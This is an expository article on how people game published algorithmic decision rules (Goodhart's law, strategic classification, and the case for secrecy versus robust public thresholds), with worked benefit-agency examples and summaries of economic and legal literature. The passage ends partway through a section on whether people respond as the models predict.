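# Strategic gaming of published algorithmic rules by the people they govern

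## What it means to game a published rule

Public authorities and firms use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a school place or a tax audit. When people learn how such an algorithm works, some change the information it uses so that they get a more favorable decision. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers call this gaming. They disagree about how common it is, how much harm it does, and what public authorities should do about it.

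In the standard example, a school could choose its pupils by the number of books in their homes, because studies have found that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that books are cheap, so parents who knew the rule could buy "an attic full of unread books" before the admissions round. This would raise the count without making the child any better prepared.

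In this story the school is the decision-maker, the family is the decision subject, and the formula that turns a number of books into an offer or a refusal is the decision rule. The number of books is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the school cares about but cannot observe, which is how well the child will do.

### Why a known rule weakens

The pattern in the school's records was real, but it came from families who had bought books for their own reasons, mostly to read them, and had no motive to pad the shelf. Once the school publishes its rule, some families will buy books because the school counts them. The school cannot tell from the count alone whether a home has a hundred books for that reason or because people there read, and the count predicts less as more families buy books to raise it.

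Three scholars made general versions of this point in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart said in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the processes it should monitor. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people adjust their decisions to the policy they live under, so changing the policy also changes the relationships that economists estimated under the old one.

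Goodhart based his law on the experience of central banks. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that each bank had targeted the measure of money with the steadiest link to national income, and that the links then broke down worst for the targeted measures. He describes his law as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The most quoted version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

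Nearly fifty years later, Goodhart helped give the line a formal basis. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a formula to clean records, publishes it, and then applies it to new people who can inflate their features at a cost. Suppose inflating a feature by an amount *a* costs (*c*/2)*a*², so each further increase costs more than the last, and suppose the formula gives that feature a weight *b*. A person does best by inflating it by *b*/*c*, which raises the prediction by *b*²/*c*. If the statistician doubles the weight, people inflate twice as much and the error, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias, becomes four times as large. Where costs are equal, the bias is worst for the features the formula weights most heavily, which fits what the central banks found.

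Data can also shift when nobody manipulates anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road, which then jams because so many drivers take it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performative prediction is the study of all cases in which deploying a model changes the data people later use to judge it, and gaming covers the deliberate ones.

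### Four responses to a rule

Parents who hear about the book rule can respond in several ways. They can lie, and report a hundred books when they own twenty. They can buy eighty more and leave them in boxes. They can buy the books and read them with their child, who then does better at school, if reading at home has that effect. Another family might borrow from the library every week and own few books, but have a child who would thrive at the school. Under the rule, the school would reject that child. If the parents buy a shelf of books to prevent this, they correct the rule's error.

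Gaming means changing a proxy to get a better decision without becoming more entitled to it. The lie and the boxed books both count as gaming. Reading with the child is improvement, a change that makes the person better suited to the favourable decision. The library family's purchase fits the wording of the definition of gaming, since the child is no different afterwards, but it leads the school to the right decision. It makes sense to treat this kind of change, called correction, as a separate category, though not everyone does.

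*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming broadly, as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the "key characteristic" behind it. In its example, a wellness programme judges health by food purchases and a fitness tracker. Someone who buys carrots, lets them rot and straps the tracker to the dog is gaming the programme, while someone who takes up exercise and eats vegetables is not. Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish "altered input", such as a false income on a tax return, from "altered conduct", such as buying the carrots, and treat both as gaming. They admit that the line between the two is not sharp. Strapping the tracker to the dog could count as either, since the tracker records real steps, but not the owner's. The library family is also gaming by this definition, but Bambauer and Zarsky use the word as neutrally as game theorists do.

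Hardt and colleagues instead describe gaming as the use of methods "not dishonest or against the rules" that bring an unintended advantage, which excludes lying. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) ask whether the fear of gaming justifies keeping a rule secret. They count only what they call socially undesirable gaming, meaning strategic behaviour that makes the proxy less informative about what the decision-maker is looking for. This excludes improvement and the correction of errors.

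Cofone and Strandburg's distinction is the most useful of these for an authority deciding whether to publish a rule, because it is based on the harm a response does by producing wrong decisions. It is also hard to apply, because someone has to know what each applicant deserved, and the authority uses a proxy because it does not know this.

Gaming can be hard to distinguish from improvement in practice. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates them by cause and effect. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. Skill and contributions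 would go together in the records of past applicants in either case, so the company cannot tell which is happening from the correlation alone. *Strategic Classification* and much of the formal work that followed it avoided this difficulty by assuming that people's responses change their features but not their true label. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) sets out to relax that assumption.

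The word "gaming" also implies a judgement. Miller and colleagues observe that when people label a response good or bad, they usually mean good or bad for whoever runs the system. Bambauer and Zarsky think everybody games, including teenagers who take crash courses for college entrance tests and would-be home buyers who run up and pay off credit cards to build a credit history. They expect observers to call such behaviour cheating when poorer people do it but shrewd when richer people do.

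### Where a rule is open to gaming

People cannot game every part of a rule. Cofone and Strandburg use an invented parole algorithm to distinguish three layers of proxy. The recorded data stand in for facts about the prisoner, such as past arrests, employment and conduct in prison. Those facts, combined by a formula, stand in for the prisoner's true chance of rearrest. Rearrest stands in for whether the prisoner would commit a violent crime, which is what the parole board wants to know.

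A prisoner might falsify the data, but someone else usually keeps the records. A prisoner can also change the facts the formula uses by behaving better, provided he or she knows that good behaviour counts and roughly how much. But a prisoner cannot change the board's choice of rearrest as its measure. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that authorities should generally disclose that choice, since knowing it doesn't help anyone game the formula and the public may well want to debate it.

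How much room the other layers leave depends on how closely the proxy tracks what it represents. Past performance in a very similar job is a tight proxy for an employer to use, because a candidate would find it hard to improve that record without being good at the work. Years of schooling and interview impressions are looser proxies. Sometimes even a tight proxy is easy to game. A gang's meeting place may be an excellent guide to who deals drugs until the gang learns that the police are watching it and moves.

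### The basic game

Hardt and colleagues modeled the book story as a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a rule. Each decision subject then looks at the rule, considers what it would take to change their features, and does whatever leaves them best off. Economists call a game in which one side commits before the other responds a Stackelberg game. Strategic classification, the study of rules chosen in the expectation that people will respond to them, developed from this model.

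The manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk involved in changing a feature. For a household going from 50 books to 100, it is the price of 50 books. The cost can also be a loss of value. A spammer who removes a link to malware gets the message past the filter, but the message is then worth less to the spammer.

A person with features *y* receives a decision of value *f*(*y*), and moving from *x* to *y* has cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The best response of a person who starts at *x* is the *y* that makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible. When the decision is yes or no, people who already pass stay where they are. People who fail make the lowest-cost change that would let them pass, provided it costs less than a yes is worth to them.

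The decision-maker wants as many correct decisions as possible, and Hardt and colleagues judge correctness by the features people had before they changed anything. The boxed books therefore hurt the school when they get a place for a child who should not have one, while the library family's purchase helps the school.

The game requires people to know the rule and work out the easiest way past it, and it requires the decision-maker to know how hard each change is for them. These are strong assumptions, though Miller and colleagues relax them slightly by needing only approximately best responses for their main results. Publishing the rule makes the response easier to foresee. Lucas had made that point about economic policy, arguing that outsiders can hope to forecast how people will react to a rule that the government has announced and explained, but have little hope of forecasting their reactions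 to a string of unannounced decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefit agency scores every applicant's need from 0 to 100 and wants to pay everyone whose true score is 50 or more. The scores are spread evenly, so each ten-point band holds a tenth of the applicants. The award is worth 1 to each recipient. An applicant can raise their apparent score by *d* points, without any change in actual need, at a cost of *d*/20.

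If nobody responds to the rule, a threshold of 50 produces no mistakes. Now the agency publishes the threshold. Raising a score by 20 points costs 1, the whole value of the award, so nobody will raise it further. An applicant at 45 pays 0.25 for five points and gains 0.75 overall. An applicant at 32 pays 0.90 and gains 0.10. An applicant at 30 breaks even, and below that the effort costs more than the award is worth.

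| True score | Share of applicants | Best response | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 30% | Do nothing | Refuses, correctly |
| 30 to 50 | 20% | Raise the apparent score to 50 | Pays, wrongly |
| 50 to 100 | 50% | Do nothing | Pays, correctly |

The agency accepts everyone from 30 up, so it wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. These applicants make up two in seven of the people it pays. On average, they have each spent 0.5, half of what the award is worth to them, on looking needier than they are.

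The size of the error depends on the ratio of the award to the cost of a point. If each point cost twice as much, nobody would raise their score by more than 10 points, and the error would fall to 10%. If the award were worth 2, applicants with scores as low as 10 would raise them to 50, and the agency would be wrong about 40% of all applicants. The error also depends on how the original 20% reached the threshold. If they had done so through a change that really entitled them to the award, the agency would see the same scores, including the cluster at exactly 50, but all its decisions would be right.

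The agency could set a higher threshold in anticipation, which would be a simple gaming-robust rule, but some applicants who deserve the award would then have to spend effort or money to reach it. This is called social burden. Other writers would have the agency keep the threshold secret, revise it as applicants adapt, or build the score from things that applicants can raise only by real improvement. Still others hold that some gaming is a citizen's fair defence against a bad rule and that the authority should tolerate it. These writers disagree largely about how much people game in practice, whether secrecy keeps decisions accurate, whom the secrecy serves, and who bears the burden when an authority makes its rule harder to game. The broader questions behind these disagreements are whether a rule that withstands gaming still serves the citizens it governs, and how much an AI that decides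 for the public should disclose.

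## The case for keeping the rule secret

The applicants in the benefit agency example could aim for a score of 50 because they knew 50 was enough. If the agency had kept the threshold secret, they would have had to guess how far to go and whether trying was worthwhile. Opacity means deliberately withholding a rule from the people it governs. Tax and benefit authorities commonly withhold the rules they use to choose whom to investigate, and they openly defend doing so.

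### What the authorities fear

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF) to help decide which ones to audit. Under govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 6103*, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, including this formula, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" the assessment or collection of tax or the enforcement of tax law. In emailed legal advice, the IRS (2019) interpreted this provision as also covering an individual taxpayer's score.

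In *Nosal v. Internal Revenue Service* (2021, via FindLaw), a Florida couple requested the file on their own audit under the Freedom of Information Act. The IRS released 925 pages and withheld parts of six, which contained DIF score information. It cited the exemptions for material that another statute protects and for law-enforcement techniques. The couple did not contest the withholding, and the judge noted that courts have "routinely held" the scores exempt.

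British departments give similar reasons. The campaign group Privacy International asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, how its system flags claimants for fraud investigation. The group's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* reports that the department refused to give its criteria or code, saying this would "prejudice the prevention and detection of fraud and crime." *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, confirms that the department relied on an exemption in freedom of information law. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, writes that an official inspector recommended that the Home Office publish as much as possible about a tool for sorting visa applications. The Home Office refused, saying this would help "unscrupulous parties" to manipulate the immigration system.

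Officials who argue for secrecy usually have organised fraud in mind. The benefits department's annual report for 2017–2018 discussed using artificial intelligence against "organised criminal gangs committing large-scale benefit fraud." A gang that knows what triggers an investigation can write hundreds of claims to avoid one. An ordinary claimant files one claim and at worst might misstate it slightly, perhaps by leaving out a few hours of work. The loss from each such claim is small, but a published rule could tempt a great many people to do the same.

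Gangs are the most likely to work out a secret rule for themselves. Bambauer and Zarsky's *The Algorithm Game* gives the example of American police whose guidelines for spotting drug couriers on interstate highways listed a single key on the keychain, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a large drug operation knows where its drivers have run into trouble, while innocent travellers do not. An authority that wants to keep its rule secret must also stop people from sending in trial cases to see how it reacts.

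Authorities have a separate reason to keep individual cases secret. The judge in *Nosal* accepted that a taxpayer who learns of a pending investigation might destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses. That danger ends when the investigation does, but a selection formula remains worth hiding for as long as the authority uses it.

### When hidden checks deter more

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) examines when an authority that cannot check everything should announce what it will check. Suppose the police can watch ten of a road's 100 miles, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is $100. Drivers who know these numbers but not which miles the police have chosen face an expected fine of $10 for each mile they speed.

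Suppose the police watch ten miles of a 100-mile road. If they keep the locations secret, a driver who gains $5 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, because the expected fine is more than $5 a mile. If they publish the locations, the same driver will slow down for the ten watched miles and speed for the other 90, so secrecy works much better for this driver. But a driver who gains $20 a mile will speed everywhere if the locations are secret, because $20 is more than the expected fine. Publishing the locations would at least make that driver slow down on the ten watched miles.

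Hiding the checks deters more when the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Announcing them deters more when that product is less than the gain but the full penalty is greater. Lazear's main concern was school tests, which cover only part of what pupils should know. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what will be tested. Those who find learning hard may decide that such an uncertain reward isn't worth the effort, so Lazear concludes that schools should tell these pupils exactly what the test requires.

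In the case of benefits, this theory better supports keeping the rule secret from ordinary claimants than from gangs. A modest chance of a check will deter someone who would gain a little by slightly misstating a claim and could lose a lot. A gang that uses false identities has much less to fear from penalties. Secrecy may still help the authority catch the gang, since hidden checks find some offenders they did not deter, but Lazear's speeding example covers only deterrence.

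*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police can sometimes deter more crime by concentrating their checks and announcing that they are doing so. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. The police cannot tell the two groups apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check. That deters nobody in the second group, so half of the citizens commit a crime.

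Suppose half of the citizens have brown eyes, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. Then no brown-eyed person commits a crime, but half of the blue-eyed people do, so the overall crime rate falls to one in four with the same number of checks.

In the general model, a person commits a crime if the gain *x* is greater than *pT*, where *p* is the chance of a check and *T* is the penalty. Whether a crackdown helps depends on how crime responds as checks become more frequent. If each additional check deters fewer people than the last, the police should spread their checks evenly. If checks deter few people until they become frequent, the police should concentrate them on one group, and they never need more than two levels of checking. People must know which group they are in, or they will not respond to the difference,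 and they must not be able to switch groups easily.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced which section of highway they would watch and in which six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic, the exact spot or how long the radar would run. They generally hid the radar so that drivers would not brake beside it and then speed up again. Eeckhout and colleagues studied the province's records for 2000–2003, which covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The announced sections rotated fairly mechanically, so the economists could compare them with the others to estimate how much speeding a further increase in enforcement would deter.

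### Unsure which task counts

Uncertainty can also affect what people work on. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which part of the syllabus their examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made a similar proposal for England's National Health Service, whose organisations had learned to game the published indicators used to score them. They wanted the assessors to add randomness, at the expense of transparency.

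In the model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks about equally well. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, some workers will put all their effort into the one they find easier. Even if the employer offers a choice of such contracts, no set of them can get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

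The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, one that pays more for the first task and one that pays more for the second, and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is done. A worker who neglects one task then risks being paid mostly for that task, so a worker who dislikes risk has reason to split their effort more evenly.

The employer must also pay workers more to accept the risk of the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the employer already knows which task is easier for the worker, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make them work on both tasks, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task. The coin toss can be better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance accurately.

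Hospitals and schools fit this model better than benefit claimants do, because they divide their effort among tasks that matter to the public. A worker in the model can also turn down the job, so the employer has to pay more to compensate for the uncertainty it creates. Someone who depends on a benefit cannot realistically refuse it, so an agency that makes its decisions less predictable shifts the risk to claimants, and the burden will not appear in its own budget.

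### A hidden rule is different from a lottery

In these economists' main arguments, people know the rule but cannot predict the outcome of a draw. Lazear's drivers know the speed limit, the fine and the number of patrols, and the worker in the coin-toss model knows both pay formulas and the odds. A secret scoring formula, by contrast, is already fixed, and officials know it but the people it governs do not.

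A secret formula can leak, and people can infer it from past decisions. A fair lottery avoids this problem because knowing last year's result gives nobody an advantage this year. Outsiders can also verify a published lottery by comparing the odds the agency announced with the checks it carried out. However, Ederer and colleagues find that an employer can get similar effects without committing to a coin toss, by waiting until the work is done to choose the formula. This is closer to what a secretive authority does, but it works only if the worker cannot guess the choice.

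A benefits agency could announce that it will choose which claims to audit at random. Suppose that a false claim gains a claimant £500 if the agency doesn't check it and costs them £2,000 if it does, and that claimants care only about money. False claims then lose money on average if the chance of a check is above 20%. If the agency can check a quarter of all claims, nobody has a reason to cheat.

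If the agency can check only a tenth of claims, a lottery over all of them deters nobody. It could instead concentrate its checks, as the announced crackdowns did, by stating publicly that claims ending in any of four digits face a 25% chance of a check and the rest face none. This uses the same number of checks and deters false claims in 40% of cases, as long as claimants cannot choose their claim numbers. But it openly treats identical claimants differently, which may be hard for a public body to justify.

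Random audits use up checks on people who show no sign of fraud, so an agency that can make only a few checks will usually want a risk score as well. Some random checks are still useful alongside the score, because they mean nobody can be sure of escaping attention and they let the agency estimate how much fraud the score misses. The agency can announce that it makes random checks without revealing anything about the score's formula.

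### Secrecy and the other countermeasures

Authorities that give up secrecy may turn to other defenses against gaming that people like less. Bambauer and Zarsky list several, including collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, adding randomness and relying on features that people can hardly change. Collecting more data can mean more surveillance, and a score built from features that people cannot change gives them no way to improve it. A defender of secrecy can argue that it lets an authority keep using informative features that people could easily fake if they knew about them.

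Bambauer and Zarsky judge gaming and countermeasures by their effects on autonomy, accuracy, the distribution of benefits and efficiency. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but it often makes decisions less accurate. Gaming takes information, time and money, which richer and better-educated people generally have more of, although poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. It also uses up the effort of both the people who game a rule and those who try to stop them.

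These effects can favour secrecy when the people who would game a published rule are better off than those who would not. However, Bambauer and Zarsky do not rank the four values, and they make only modest policy recommendations. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), an earlier draft of Cofone and Strandburg's paper on secrecy, calls Bambauer and Zarsky's work one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming but notes that they do not examine closely when disclosure leads to it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game a rule only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Making people guess a rule can also add error, which computer scientists call the price of opacity.

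### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Secrecy also has a defence in legal theory. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, takes up Bentham's observation that the criminal law both commands people not to steal and commands judges to punish those who do. Dan-Cohen calls rules for the public conduct rules and rules for officials decision rules, and argues that the two need not have the same content.

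Meir Dan-Cohen asks readers to imagine the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules meant for it. He calls this acoustic separation. His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime under a threat. Lawmakers may want people to resist threats as firmly as they can, which is a reason not to tell them about the defence. They may also think it unfair to punish someone for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have withstood either. The law could serve both aims if judges alone knew about the defence.

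Tax audits are a good example of this distinction. The law requires taxpayers to report their income truthfully, and they can obey it without knowing how the IRS chooses which returns to audit. Learning the formula would mainly show them how much they could get away with.

Dan-Cohen's argument only partly supports secret audit rules. He notes that a hidden rule more lenient than the public one is unlikely to upset anyone, because few people will complain that they escaped a punishment they expected. That reasoning does not cover a secret fraud score that exposes an honest person to an investigation. He concludes that sending different messages to the public and to officials is compatible with the rule of law but exposes moral dilemmas the law cannot escape. He also accepts that people might guess the officials' rules from their decisions, even if the officials never gave reasons.

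### Fair notice and the right to contest

The most immediate objection to secrecy is that people should be able to know the rules that govern them. Defenders of secret audit selection can answer that taxpayers already know their duties, and that fair notice does not require telling them their odds of escaping detection. This answer fails when the hidden rule decides who is entitled to a benefit. If an agency will not say what counts as need, claimants cannot tell whether to apply or what evidence to bring. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for a rule that selects claims for checking than for one that grants or refuses a benefit.

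People also find it hard to challenge a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. Sinclair describes how the benefits department repeatedly investigated members of the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, then refused to disclose any of the factors in its fraud-detection system when the coalition asked for them. According to Privacy International, the department says that a human being always makes the final decision and that nobody loses a benefit through an automated one. If so, a claimant can contest the final decision without knowing what prompted the investigation. But an honest claimant whom the department keeps investigating and clearing may have no adverse decision to appeal against, and an error in the data could go on triggering new investigations.

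Sinclair argues that authorities could disclose far more without much risk. People cannot easily change a feature such as their nationality, and they have little reason to lie about something the authority will verify. Banks tell customers which factors affect a credit score but keep the exact weights secret. An authority worried about organised fraud can reply that a gang can choose members who already have the right features. In the "Carnival Booth" attack, which Bambauer and Zarsky mention, a group sends its members through airport screening on harmless trips and later uses those whom the screeners did not stop. But such a group can succeed without seeing the formula, so secrecy offers limited protection.

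American police lack this kind of secrecy because they must document and explain the basis for every arrest and for most stops and searches. A drug ring can therefore learn what gave its driver away. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, police can instead watch bridges that couriers would find hard to avoid, use dogs to detect the smell of drugs, which couriers cannot easily remove, and change the combination of signs they treat as suspicious.

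## The case for publishing a rule built to withstand gaming

An authority can also choose its rule by anticipating how people will respond once they learn it, as strategic classification does. If the authority expects applicants to add 20 points to their scores, it can publish a threshold that is 20 points higher.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because outsiders may learn the rule anyway. They add that transparency is highly desirable in matters of public interest, and that regulations sometimes require it. They hope that published rules can sometimes perform about as well as secret ones, but accept that in other cases the analysis may show that a good rule has to stay secret.

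The field grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detection. *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, belongs to an early line of research that treated filtering as a contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues thought this was a poor model for decisions about citizens, since a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits the student. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modeled a designer who commits to a filter before the adversary responds. They defined success on the sample of cases the designer had collected, whereas Hardt and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered the people the rule would be applied to later.

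### How to find the best published rule

In the model by Hardt and colleagues, a yes is worth +1 to the person being judged and a no is worth −1, so people will change their features to turn a no into a yes if doing so costs them less than 2. The decision-maker knows what each change costs but has to learn who deserves a yes from a sample of past cases.

The main result concerns what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, which have the form

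*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)).

Here *c*₂(*y*) is the price of having features *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the credit a person gets for already having features *x*. In the book example, both are the price of the books, and a family that gets rid of books pays nothing.

With costs like these, the decision-maker needs only a threshold on *c*₂. For any published rule, suppose *s* is the lowest value of *c*₂ among the features that earn a yes. People who need to change will aim for features with that value, because their *c*₁(*x*) is the same wherever they go. They gain by moving there if *s* − *c*₁(*x*) is less than 2, and the other details of the rule don't affect who gets in. The decision-maker could therefore accept everyone whose features have a *c*₂ of at least *s*, and the same people would get a yes.

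This reduces the search for a rule to choosing one number. For each person in the sample, the algorithm finds the highest threshold that person would be willing to reach. It then counts the mistakes each threshold would produce across the sample once everyone had responded, does the same for accepting nobody, and keeps the option with the fewest. With enough past cases, the error comes as close as one likes to the lowest that any published rule could achieve.

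That lowest error may still be high. Once people have responded, the rule can separate them only by the size of the credit *c*₁ they started with. No published rule will sort people well if those who deserve a yes are not the ones whose original features would be hard to acquire.

### From 50 to 70

In the benefit example, the award is worth 1 and each added point costs 1/20, so nobody will add more than 20 points. Both *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the score divided by 20. The agency wants to pay everyone whose true score is 50 or more, so it should publish a threshold of 70.

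| True score | Share of applicants | Best response | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 50% | Do nothing | Refuses, correctly |
| 50 to 70 | 20% | Raise the apparent score to 70 | Pays, correctly |
| 70 to 100 | 30% | Do nothing | Pays, correctly |

An applicant at 49 would have to spend 1.05 to get an award worth 1 and so does not try, while an applicant at 51 spends 0.95 and gets it. Someone at exactly 50 breaks even, so the agency might set the threshold slightly below 70 to be sure of including them.

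The shift equals the value of the award divided by the cost of a point. Hardt and colleagues value the award at 2 where this example uses 1, so in their units a point would cost 1/10. If the award were actually worth twice as much and points still cost 1/20, applicants would add up to 40 points and the threshold would have to be 90. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* derives a similar shift for scores that combine several features. When costs rise in proportion to the change, people work on whichever feature raises their score at the lowest cost per point, and that cost limits how far they will raise it.

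The threshold of 70 makes every decision correct, but it does not stop people from inflating their scores. A fifth of applicants still do so at an average cost of 0.5 each, the same share and cost as when the threshold was 50. These applicants now deserve the award, so their spending is a social burden. An applicant with a true score of 60 who reports it honestly gets nothing. A school may be able to accept parents buying extra books, but a benefit agency can hardly rely on claimants to overstate their need when it also punishes them for false statements.

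### Harder costs and a test on spam

Costs are not always separable. A claimant might find it easy to look like a carer and easy to look like a tenant, but hard to go from one to the other. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to cases where people can choose the easiest of several routes, each with a separable cost. The best rule then combines one threshold for each route, and the time to find it can grow exponentially with the number of routes.

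For costs in general, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the decision-maker knows exactly what everyone deserves, and even if costs behave like ordinary distances. But the result concerns the worst case and a very small margin of error, so an agency may still be able to find a reasonably good rule for a particular benefit.

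Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used 15 of the 60 available features and rated each by how much a spammer would lose by changing it. They rated adding words at 0.1 per standard deviation, and gaining followers and removing links at 1 each.

They compared their rule with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't account for gaming. To make the test harder, they gave their algorithm different costs from those they used to simulate the spammers' responses. Their rule was still more accurate with even a small amount of gaming, which shows that the method can tolerate some mistakes about costs. A hybrid of the two methods often balanced ordinary accuracy and resistance to gaming better. But no actual spammer responded to either rule, and the researchers describe their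 cost values as "rather arbitrary".

### When some people game better than others

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 corrects for gaming because gaming is equally difficult for every applicant. If some applicants could add up to 40 points and others none, two applicants with apparent scores of 70 might have true scores of 70 and 35, and no threshold could separate them.

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight a decision-maker should give to such a score. Each person has a natural score *η*, which they would show if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability *γ*. If the decision-maker gives the score a weight *β*, the person shows

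*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. The decision-maker wants an award that matches *η* but sees only *x*. The more weight the score carries, the more it reflects gaming ability.

Suppose *m* is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability have equal variance and are unrelated. A naive decision-maker who studied data from before the rule existed would choose a weight of 1. People would then game the score, and new data would justify a lower weight. If the decision-maker kept re-estimating it and publishing the result, the weight would settle at about 0.68, where it fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that a decision-maker who can commit to a weight in advance should choose an even lower one, which here is about 0.59.

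A weight of 0.68 is the best one for the existing data, so a small reduction barely worsens the decisions based on them. It also gives people less reason to game the score, which makes the data more informative. The decision-maker therefore benefits from reducing the weight until the loss from underusing the score with any further reduction would equal the gain from better data.

In this model, if the formula corrects for the average amount of gaming, a weight of 1 produces an average squared error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. The error falls to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the improvement in this example comes from taking gaming into account at all. But Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can bring much larger gains when the people with the highest natural scores tend to be the worst at gaming.

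Keeping the commitment is difficult. Because people game less at 0.59, an official who analysed the resulting data would conclude that the weight should be 0.74. If the agency then raised the weight, people would game more and the advantage would disappear. A bank that underused credit scores would lose out to its competitors, but a benefit agency has no competitors, and legislation could perhaps fix its weights.

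If the authority also cares about the money and effort people spend on gaming, it should reduce the weight further. But the advice can reverse if gaming ability is itself worth rewarding. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well at university. When a rule uses several features, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a field experiment in Kenya.

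### What chance can add

An authority cannot always raise its threshold far enough to keep out unqualified people, because the score may have a maximum that they can reach. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that publishing odds of acceptance can then work better than publishing a fixed rule.

In their example, half of the applicants have a score of 2, the highest possible, and deserve a yes. The other half have a score of 1 and do not. A yes is worth 1, and going from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the authority accepts only those who show a 2, everyone will show a 2, so any fixed rule is wrong about half of the applicants. But suppose it accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Moving up would then improve an applicant's chances by 0.5, which equals the cost, so nobody has a reason to move and the authority is right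 75% of the time.

The benefit agency could likewise refuse everyone scoring below 40, pay everyone above 60, and in between raise the chance of an award by 5 percentage points for each point of need. An extra point would bring applicants 0.05 of an award on average and cost them the same amount, so nobody would gain by inflating their score.

This lottery would misclassify 5% of applicants, while the threshold of 70 misclassifies none. However, it would save deserving applicants what they spend to reach 70, which averages 0.1 across all applicants. Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus this spending, which gives the lottery 0.95 and the threshold 0.90. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their features.

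An applicant with a true score of 55 would probably object to a lottery that gives them a one-in-four chance of losing an award they deserve. The law may also require an authority to treat identical applicants the same way. And once everyone shows their true score, the agency would be tempted to drop the lottery and pay everyone at 50 or above, since it could then make better decisions. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one.

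They propose making the features themselves noisy, for example by restricting the information the authority may see. A fixed rule applied to a noisy score gives people much the same odds as a lottery, and officials cannot remove the noise when it suits them. In one of their examples, noise also makes decisions equally accurate for two equally deserving groups when one can game the rule more easily than the other. But the applicant at 55 would be no happier to lose an award because of noise than because of a lottery.

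### Whether people respond as the model predicts

A threshold of 70 relies on deserving applicants to know that they must raise their scores and to do it well. If nobody responded, the agency would wrongly refuse everyone between 50 and 70, a fifth of all applicants. It made the same number of mistakes with a published threshold of 50 when everybody responded.

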